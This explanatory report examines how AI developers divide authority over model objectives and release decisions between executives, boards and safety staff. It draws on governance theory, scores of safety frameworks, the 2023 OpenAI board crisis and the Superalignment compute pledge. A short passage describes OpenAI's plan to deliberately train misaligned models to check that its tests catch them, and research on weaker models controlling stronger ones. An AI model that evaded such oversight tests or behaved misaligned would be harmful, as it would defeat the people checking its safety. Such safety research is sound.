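# How authority over objectives is divided between AI developers' leadership and their safety staff

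## Who sets objectives and who judges them in an AI company

Companies that develop advanced AI models choose what the models are for, build them, and largely judge for themselves whether they are fit to release. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), xAI (founded by Elon Musk), and Meta (owner of Facebook). More has become public about disputes inside OpenAI than inside the other four, but this does not show that its conduct was better or worse.

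Leadership consists of the chief executive and the other executives who can approve, fund or stop a model. Safety staff are the employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's AI systems. The board of directors has authority over both groups, and it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. An executive and a safety researcher can disagree about a model in good faith. The outcome depends a good deal on who has the right to decide and who knows more.

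### Three levels of objective

An objective is what a company, a model or a release should achieve, together with the standard for judging success. The highest level is the company's aims, such as building the most capable model on the market, earning enough to pay for the next one, or preventing a catastrophe. The next level is the model's intended behaviour, such as whether a chatbot should answer a question about growing a virus, or whose instructions it should follow when the customer and the developer want different things. The lowest level is the standard for release, which covers the results a model must reach in evaluations (tests of what it can do or how it behaves) and the safeguards the company must have in place before customers get access. Many large developers publish part of this standard in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests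 for and what it must do when it finds them.

People who agree on a general objective can still disagree on a more specific one. A chief executive and a safety researcher may both want AI to benefit humanity and the model to refuse to help with weapons, but disagree about whether 95 refusals in 100 attempts are enough.

Published standards leave a lot of room for that kind of disagreement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and finds that they set quite different thresholds for harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Meta's threshold applies only where a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous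 scenario, so a model passes if it adds nothing to what people can already get elsewhere. None of the twelve companies states what probability it would accept for a harm of a given severity. Whoever judges a finished model therefore has to decide what probability is acceptable, and so sets part of the objective while applying it.

### Four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how organisations survive when the people who run them do not bear most of the gains and losses from their own decisions. The two economists split a decision into four steps:

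- initiation, the making of a proposal;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- implementation, the carrying out;
- monitoring, the measurement of how the decision-makers performed, and the rewards that follow.

They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". An organisation separates the two when no individual has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision.

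After a company finishes training a model, its head of product might initiate a decision by proposing to sell access from the first of next month. Safety staff then test whether the model would help an amateur make a pathogen. They find that it gives useful help in some attempts, and that a filter catches most of these. The attempts that the filter misses are the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and someone must accept or refuse it. The chief executive ratifies the proposal by accepting this risk and signing. The testers provide evidence for that decision but do not make it. Engineers then implement the decision by opening the model to customers behind the filter. Monitoring, in Fama and Jensen's sense, includes more than watching for misuse. Someone also compares what happened with what the head of product and the testers predicted, and the result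 affects pay, promotion or dismissal. The company had already decided how much help with a pathogen would be too much, and that earlier decision went through the same four steps.

If the head of product also appoints the testers and the people who review their report, and the chief executive signs whatever the reviewers pass, the head of product gains most of the control over the release, even though the organisation chart still assigns the four steps to different people. He can choose reviewers who share his view of acceptable risk, so he never needs to pressure them afterwards. Reviewers also know that he will decide on their next post, which gives them a reason not to object. Monitoring also returns to him, since he now measures the reviewers' performance. A reviewer who held up a harmless model looks like a poor reviewer, and nobody can point to the harm that a justified delay prevented.

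Fama and Jensen considered a version of this problem on company boards. They expected that a company would need its board's consent to fire top managers who sit on the board, because this protects those managers from reprisals by their colleagues and keeps information flowing upwards. A safety reviewer would need comparable protection from reprisals.

Fama and Jensen thought it natural for inside managers to nominate the outside directors of a well-run company, since managers know which expertise the board lacks. But they were describing companies with freely traded shares, where a hostile buyer can remove the managers and the board if internal control fails. A company without traded shares, or one whose founder holds most of the votes, lacks that last resort. For nonprofit organisations, which nobody can take over, they expected boards to have few or no insiders among the voting members.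 They were also not much worried by dominant chief executives, because they supposed that most worked well with their organisations' controls instead of suppressing them.

The theory has a limit that matters more for AI than for most products. Separation protects what Fama and Jensen call residual claimants, the people entitled to the money left after the organisation has paid everyone else. In a large company these are the shareholders. Most people whom a dangerous model might harm are not shareholders, so a board that ratified and monitored decisions faultlessly on the shareholders' behalf could still approve a release that outsiders would have refused.

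### Formal and real authority

The chief executive who signs may know far less about the model than the people who prepared the papers. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior holds the formal right and a subordinate looks for projects to propose. With probability E the superior learns everything about the possible projects, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns everything with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. If she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. His proposal therefore prevails with probability

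(1 − E)e.

Suppose the superior is informed with probability E = 0.3 and the subordinate with probability e = 0.8. The superior makes her own choice in 30 per cent of cases. The subordinate decides when he is informed and she is not, which happens in 56 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.8). In the remaining 14 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The subordinate therefore controls almost twice as many decisions as the superior, even though she holds the right to decide. He gets his favourite project even more often than that, because an informed superior sometimes wants the same one. If their favourites coincide half the time, his total rises by 0.15 (0.3 × 0.5) to 0.71.

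This result depends on several assumptions. All projects look alike until someone investigates, and an investigation reveals everything or nothing. Both parties investigate at the same time, and each additional unit of effort burdens them more than the last. Nobody can describe the projects in a contract beforehand. In the basic version, the subordinate receives a fixed wage and does not respond to financial incentives. Each party knows that at least one project is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random. The subordinate's preferred project is never worse for the superior than doing nothing.

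That last assumption is the weakest one for AI, where a product team's favourite release could be much worse than no release. Aghion and Tirole also consider the case where it fails and one of the serious candidates would bring the superior a loss. If the subordinate's information is "hard", meaning that the superior can verify it once he shows it to her, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that project out. Similarly, an executive who cannot judge a model herself can demand test results that rule out the worst outcome, but this doesn't work if she has only the team's word.

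E and e also depend on each other. Raising E to 0.6 in the example would cut the subordinate's share to 0.32 if e stayed at 0.8, but e would fall too, since a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Other circumstances push authority downwards. A superior with many teams under her knows less about each. When a product has a short life on the market, each day of checking uses up a larger share of that time, so she checks briefly and is more likely to accept the proposal as it stands. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A board that first hears of a model in the week of its launch is in much the same position.

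In the economists' model, a firm does best when a superior is somewhat overloaded, because her inattention encourages her subordinate to take initiative. The calculation includes her profit and the subordinate's private benefit but not harm to third parties, so it gives no reason to think that an overloaded chief executive is good for safety.

The subordinate's role in Aghion and Tirole's model fits a product team reporting to the chief executive, or a chief executive reporting to the board, quite well, but it fits safety staff less well. A tester's knowledge gives him real authority when leadership is waiting for his proposal. A leader who already wants the release doesn't need one, so what the tester knows matters only if someone with formal authority will look at it, and he may not volunteer it. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's is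 better off keeping early information to himself, because a better-informed superior overrules him more often. Organisational researchers study a related reluctance to speak up under the term "employee voice".

### The three lines model and internal audit

A board has the same difficulty overseeing executives, because its non-executive members work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. Many companies, especially in finance, address this with the three lines model, the Institute of Internal Auditors' scheme for dividing up risk management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the model. The first line makes and sells the products and bears ultimate responsibility for managing their risks. The second line gives expert help to the first, and also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, a team that takes no part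 in core operations, is independent of senior management and reports to the board.

In the imaginary release, the head of product and the engineers are the first line and the testers are the second. An internal auditor would tell the board whether the pathogen test could have detected the danger at all, but would not repeat the test. As Schuett explains the difference, a chief risk officer reports how large the risk is, while the head of internal audit reports how far the board can trust that figure.

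Based on public information in 2024, Schuett found no leading AI developer that seemed to have an internal audit function. He argues that internal auditors could notice dangerous capabilities that the company never tested for, and challenge overly optimistic interpretations of results by the people who built the model and want to see it released. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Some frameworks require a pause in development when safeguards fall short, and a pause costs so much that the staff involved have a strong motive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Employees who have seen misconduct could also report it to the auditors, who are independent of management but inside the company, so sensitive technical details would not have to leave it.

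Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction and might delay a release by weeks or months, although he thinks a delay can also help the developer. For example, Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. He also concedes that few people know both AI and auditing, and that nobody has yet worked out audit methods for the most advanced models. Internal auditors formally answer to the board, but senior managers often find informal ways to influence them and can capture them. Schuett describes staying independent as a continuing struggle for every internal audit function. He therefore wants outside auditors and independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as well as internal auditors.

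Capture is the most serious of these limits. If the auditors' budget and careers depend in practice on the chief executive, the company has added another reviewer controlled by the person whose proposals are being reviewed, which is the problem audit should correct. The positive evidence on internal audit also comes from other industries, where studies link it to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Schuett leaves its effectiveness at AI developers to future research.

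### How the companies' safety frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI measured how much of these arrangements the developers have put in writing. They scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 0 per cent on a criterion that its framework does not mention and 100 per cent for exemplary treatment, and a commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher initially scored governance, another scored the other three groups, and two more reviewed all the scores.

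The study grades documents rather than conduct, so a careless company can score well by promising a lot, while a careful one that publishes little scores badly. xAI, for instance, released its model Grok 4 without an accompanying report, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The marks are also based on whether a framework describes a process, not on how good the process is. The wording still has some legal weight, because a Californian law, SB-53, provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

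On governance, the graders looked for named owners of each risk, rules for deciding whether a model may go ahead, an executive risk officer, people assigned to challenge management, internal and external audit, and a board risk committee. The table shows the five main developers' scores as percentages, or as ranges where the study's discussion gives only a range.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Rules for go/no-go decisions | Challenge to management | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
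|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 10 or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 50 or more | 10 or less | 10 | 10 | 10 or less |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 or less | 10 | 10 | 10 or less |

The median score among the twelve companies was 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent for governance. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 75 per cent for governance, so a lack of examples does not explain the low marks. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, had the third-highest overall score, 24 per cent. Anthropic's marks refer to version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that drops its commitment to pause unilaterally. Other rankings differ.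 AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

Four of the five companies score fairly well on rules for go/no-go decisions, but none scores well on internal audit. In Fama and Jensen's terms, they have written down who ratifies a release but much less about who checks the ratifier. A framework can score 75 per cent for its decision rules while leaving the decision with the executive who wants the release. OpenAI scores highly on board oversight because a board committee can review leadership's decisions and the board can reverse them. Its framework still makes leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", and leadership may decide without the company's internal safety advisory group. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve with a clearly described executive risk officer,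 but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer makes the decisions or challenges them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework left "the ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the risk officer together.

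## OpenAI, November 2023: the board removes the chief executive and he returns

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had an almost unrestricted right to do so, but most of the company's employees threatened to leave and the main investor opposed the decision. Within five days the directors agreed to take him back. The case shows that opposition from staff and a main investor can limit such a right in practice.

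### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a company that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. The company's operating agreement tied it to the nonprofit's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is safe and benefits everyone. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that criticised OpenAI's later restructuring plans, quotes the agreement and interprets it as placing this mission above every other obligation, including profit.

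Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put in $10 billion in early 2023 but got no vote on its board. Fortune (2023) noted during the crisis that investors usually sit on a private company's board, but OpenAI's investors had no power at that level. Altman had told legislators earlier that year, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and that its investment provided the capital and supercomputers OpenAI needed to develop its technology.

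*Non-profit motives* lists six board members before the crisis. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority of the board could add or remove directors, and the board answered to nobody else. OpenAI (2023) stated that the independent directors held no equity in the company. Sutskever did hold equity at the time, and later answered questions about it under oath.

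Three of OpenAI's six directors were insiders, a far larger share than Fama and Jensen expected on a nonprofit's board. The three independent directors needed an insider's vote to form a majority, and Sutskever gave them one. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and on a board of nine the same four votes would have been one short of a majority.

### From the removal to the return

The directors voted to remove Altman on 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, and announced the decision the next day. They wrote that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and his board seat. He was to stay on as an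 executive, but he resigned in protest the same day.

Murati then moved to rehire Altman (Fortune, 2023), and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Over 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. The threat was serious because Microsoft was prepared to hire them. Altman later thanked its executives for having been "ready to welcome all of us" if he could not get OpenAI back.

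On 21 November the parties agreed that Altman and Brockman would return. OpenAI published the terms on 29 November. Altman became chief executive again and Murati went back to her old post. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor joined as chairman, along with the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point. The new board promised an independent review of the events. Altman told the staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

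Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI in a letter that seven months of meetings had given it insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence" (Fortune, 2024).

### What the directors said they had not been told

For six months, the board's statement about Altman's candour was almost the only public explanation for his removal. In May 2024 Toner gave details on a podcast, and Fortune (2024) summarised them. She said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 without warning its own board, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. She also alleged that "on multiple occasions" he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which left it unable to judge how well they worked.

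This third allegation matters most for the division of power over safety. If directors ask whether the people responsible for testing a model have approved it and the chief executive answers falsely, the directors still have the right to stop the release but don't know they have a reason to.

The trial in *Musk v. Altman* added testimony under oath. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

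Toner confirmed her account of ChatGPT in a video deposition and said the directors heard the news when an OpenAI employee asked one of them whether the board knew. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her reasons for her vote. They included a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes", and complaints that two members of his management team had brought to the board. Those two, Murati and Sutskever, supplied the documents behind the decision.

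Murati's evidence largely agrees with this. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as being worried about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also testified that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others. But she described her criticism as "completely management related", which does not suggest she thought OpenAI's models were too dangerous to release.

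Sutskever had weighed his doubts about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said that he had talked with the independent directors and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for screenshots. He prepared a 52-page memo, which opened with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", and sent it only to the three independent directors, by an email set to disappear. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. A similar memo criticised Brockman. Sutskever testified that he had thought it appropriate to dismiss Altman, and that he kept the memo from him because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear".

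Opposing lawyers could question everyone who gave this testimony, but no court has ruled on whether it is true. The nine jurors found after about two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The dispute then headed to appeal with its central claims still open, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested*.

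### The Deployment Safety Board

The most specific complaints about safety concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a committee that reviewed new models before release. Keach Hagey, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, described it as a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, while some coverage of the trial calls it an internal one. Its procedures were new, and Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial for *The Verge*. Toner also compared building AI models to alchemy, because there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. DSB approval therefore meant that a group of people had reviewed and accepted a model, but it did not prove that the model was safe.

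Hagey's account begins in the winter of 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises it as follows. Altman told the directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was then preparing, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If the account is right, Altman gave the board a false report on the matter about which it most needed accurate information from him, although the summary does not establish whether he knew it was false.

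The dispute about India also concerned GPT-4, which Microsoft tested there before its release without the committee's approval. Windows Central, which also relied on the *Journal*'s reporting, described this as a major breach of confidence. Because Microsoft ran the test, the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell his board about it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told the jury that the model had not posed a huge risk. She was concerned about the precedent, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as wanting "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably" before the technology became more powerful. On that view, a company should treat a skipped review as a failure even when the model turns out to be harmless, because the staff will follow the same habits with the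 next one.

The GPT-4 Turbo episode, which involved a later version, took place inside management. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer. Sutskever's memo lists the same incident under a heading about Altman "lying to Mira" over Kwon's opinion.

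Sutskever's memo does not independently corroborate Murati's testimony, because he took the story and the screenshots from her and did not speak to Kwon. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He had thought at the time that he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge". Murati's testimony, given under penalty of perjury, is still direct evidence of what Altman said to her, though whether the model escaped review is a separate question.

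In each of the three episodes, someone who needed to know whether a review had taken place received a wrong answer or no answer. None of the episodes shows that OpenAI released a dangerous model.

### The WilmerHale review and Altman's side

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of their findings but not the report.

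WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the former board led to his dismissal, and that the board's public statement gave its reasons accurately. It concluded that the directors acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the firm, they dismissed him on a shortened timetable, without notifying important stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or letting him respond to their concerns. It also found that they believed removing him would ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that the former board "acted in good faith".

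The firm also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. This finding and Toner's account can both be true, though they appear to conflict. A director who is told of three approvals and later finds only one may conclude that she can't rely on the chief executive's next report, even if she has no opinion on whether the other two features are dangerous. WilmerHale would classify her reason as a loss of trust, while Toner would say that it concerned safety processes. The full report might show how much the DSB episodes influenced the directors.

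The committee's position also calls for some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the inquiry into Altman's dismissal, had gained their board seats through the agreement that brought him back. This doesn't show that WilmerHale's findings were wrong, and some of them are unfavorable to Altman. But the committee itself made the recommendation that followed. It expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and the board endorsed their return. Altman rejoined the board at the same time, along with three new directors. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

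The directors judged Altman without hearing from him, and the only formal investigation found no conduct that required his removal. Both findings support his side of the case. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers also questioned how the former board had worked. Sutskever agreed that he had passed on an unchecked claim about Altman's departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had reached him through two other people. He also recalled that in October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic, which he thought "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and had supported the idea at least once, but weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

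Altman used part of his testimony to attack Musk's motives, saying that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Musk's car company, Tesla. Musk's lawyers used evidence from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to challenge Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### Why the board's decision did not hold

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority offers one explanation. The board could legally dismiss Altman but could not make the company carry on without him. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, attributes the reversal of the board's decision to Microsoft, as investor and supplier, and an "irreplaceable labor force", neither of which formally controlled the nonprofit board.

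The staff's threat to resign and Microsoft's readiness to hire them depended on each other. If hundreds of researchers had resigned without a new employer, they would have lost their salaries and access to the computers they needed for their work. Microsoft could offer both, which made leaving easier. Microsoft had a large investment but no vote, so without the staff's letter it would have had less influence over the board. Employees could also hold a financial interest in OpenAI, which gave many of them a reason to protect its value, in addition to any loyalty they felt to Altman.

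The directors still had a choice. In a meeting that Sutskever described under oath, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. That answer would make no sense from a board representing shareholders, but it was at least arguable for directors with a duty to humanity, because a company that had become unsafe might do more harm by surviving. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no. The board's authority therefore failed partly because not all of its members were willing to see OpenAI destroyed.

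The other explanation is that the board lost because it prepared and explained its decision badly. The directors told staff that Altman had not been candid but gave them no way to judge the charge. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed", which he attributed to the directors' inexperience "in board matters". They had not even secured the commitment of Murati, their chosen successor. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman asked her during those days whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." She was discussing his possible return with him while privately supporting the board's original decision.

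The board had reasons for some of its secrecy. The independent directors needed Sutskever's vote, and weeks of open inquiry would have given Altman time to win him back. This was a real risk, since Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal within days. Publishing the evidence would also have exposed the two executives who had supplied it. In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the former board more broadly, arguing that Altman's allies spread a false story that played on hostility towards people worried about uncontrollable AI, and that Hagey's reporting supports most of his own account. But he also relies on anonymous sources, and the board said so little that others were free to give their own version of events.

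Murati's conduct is the best evidence that a fuller explanation may not have been enough. She had provided much of the material against Altman, yet she supported his return because she believed that the company was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Employees who learned what she knew might well have reasoned as she did. She could have changed her mind if she had been confident that OpenAI would survive without him. To give her that confidence, the board would have needed a successor whom the staff accepted and some assurance from Microsoft that it would not hire the staff away.

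Better preparation might have saved the board's decision to dismiss Altman, and the directors' mistakes probably hastened its reversal. But the board would still have depended on Microsoft and the staff. A board that needs Microsoft's assurance before it can dismiss a chief executive has already given up much of the power that OpenAI's structure was meant to keep from investors. The directors gave up the dismissal, but they obtained an outside review and kept Altman off the board for over three months.

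Campbell testified that she was concerned because the new directors on the reconstituted board lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. In a 2024 article quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that "even with every advantage", self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice", and that governments must regulate. Their experience supports the claim that a board like OpenAI's can fail, but "every advantage" overstates the position of a board that needed an insider's vote to act and, by Sutskever's account, was new to the work.

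## OpenAI's safety teams: promised computing power and changing reporting lines

OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, but the company's safety staff had no comparable right and depended on leadership for money, colleagues and computing power. Computing power, or "compute", matters especially in research on large models because one experiment can occupy hundreds of specialised chips. If leadership refuses a safety team those chips, the team may be unable to pursue its official goal even if it keeps its name and staff.

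### The pledge to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team had four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI expected existing methods, which relied on people supervising a model, to fail once the model was far more capable than its supervisors.

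The team planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as able as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work on the problem. AI systems would help people assess answers too difficult to assess unaided. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for its causes inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its tests caught them. The plan could not work without a lot of compute, so the size of the compute budget was part of the objective.

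OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". At the top of the announcement, it said the compute was for "this effort", which most readers would take to mean the new team. Further down, it said the compute was for solving superintelligence alignment, a problem to which it expected many teams to contribute.

The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said OpenAI never explained to the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have claimed to be on schedule after twelve months whether the team had received 20 units, 5 units or 1 unit.

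The base for the pledge was also fixed. If OpenAI's total computing power later grew to 400 units, a pledge worth 20 units would be only 5 per cent of it.

### The refused requests

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI allocated the team far less than 20 per cent in its quarterly compute budget reviews. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

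Murati had also checked Altman's claim that a new model could bypass the safety board. An executive can insist on a safety review for a new model and still give long-term safety research a low priority.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

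On the most generous reading, OpenAI had until 2027 to provide most of the compute, so the low share does not prove that it broke its promise. The refused requests are better evidence of leadership's priorities, because they show that the team had work ready and that executives preferred to use the chips elsewhere. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

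Five sources said the problems got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after that, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of computing power from the start. If so, even a co-founder with a board seat could not secure what the company had publicly announced. On both accounts, the team's computing budget depended on its standing with executives, and the team could not enforce the pledge.

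Other researchers at OpenAI also struggled to get computing power. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, which describes a later period, reports that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. Executives often refused people who did not work on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also felt neglected. Dataconomy attributes these claims to a *Financial Times* report based on ten current and former employees. The claims suggest that leadership favoured its main product over most other work, which would explain the refusals without any particular hostility to safety, though a safety team would still be left short of computing power.

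### Leike's resignation and the reply

Leike resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his reasons on the day he posted them. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was dissolving the team and moving them to other posts.

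Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn reads their reply as a shift in emphasis from theoretical work on controlling more powerful future models to testing the models OpenAI was developing. A reasonable argument for this shift is that researchers can experiment on existing models, and may learn more from them than from speculating about future ones. But OpenAI had founded Superalignment because it expected methods that work on current models to fail on much smarter ones. It could therefore test every new model carefully and still have abandoned the objective it announced in July 2023.

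*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute use. OpenAI had just paused some of its most advanced training. The extra compute does not fulfil the old pledge, since the monitoring covers models that OpenAI is already training or using. It does suggest that leadership will commit a large amount of compute to safety when it considers the work necessary for its current models.

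### Dissolved teams and new heads

Two other teams with a long-term purpose followed Superalignment. AGI Readiness, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes him as writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He did not think OpenAI's leadership would dispute his view of the company's readiness, so the statement is weak evidence of a quarrel. He did say that he left partly because of restrictions on what he could publish.

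The Mission Alignment team began in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and lasted about 16 months. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's task as promoting OpenAI's mission. That differs from Superalignment's technical research on controlling superintelligence, although some coverage calls the team Superalignment's successor.

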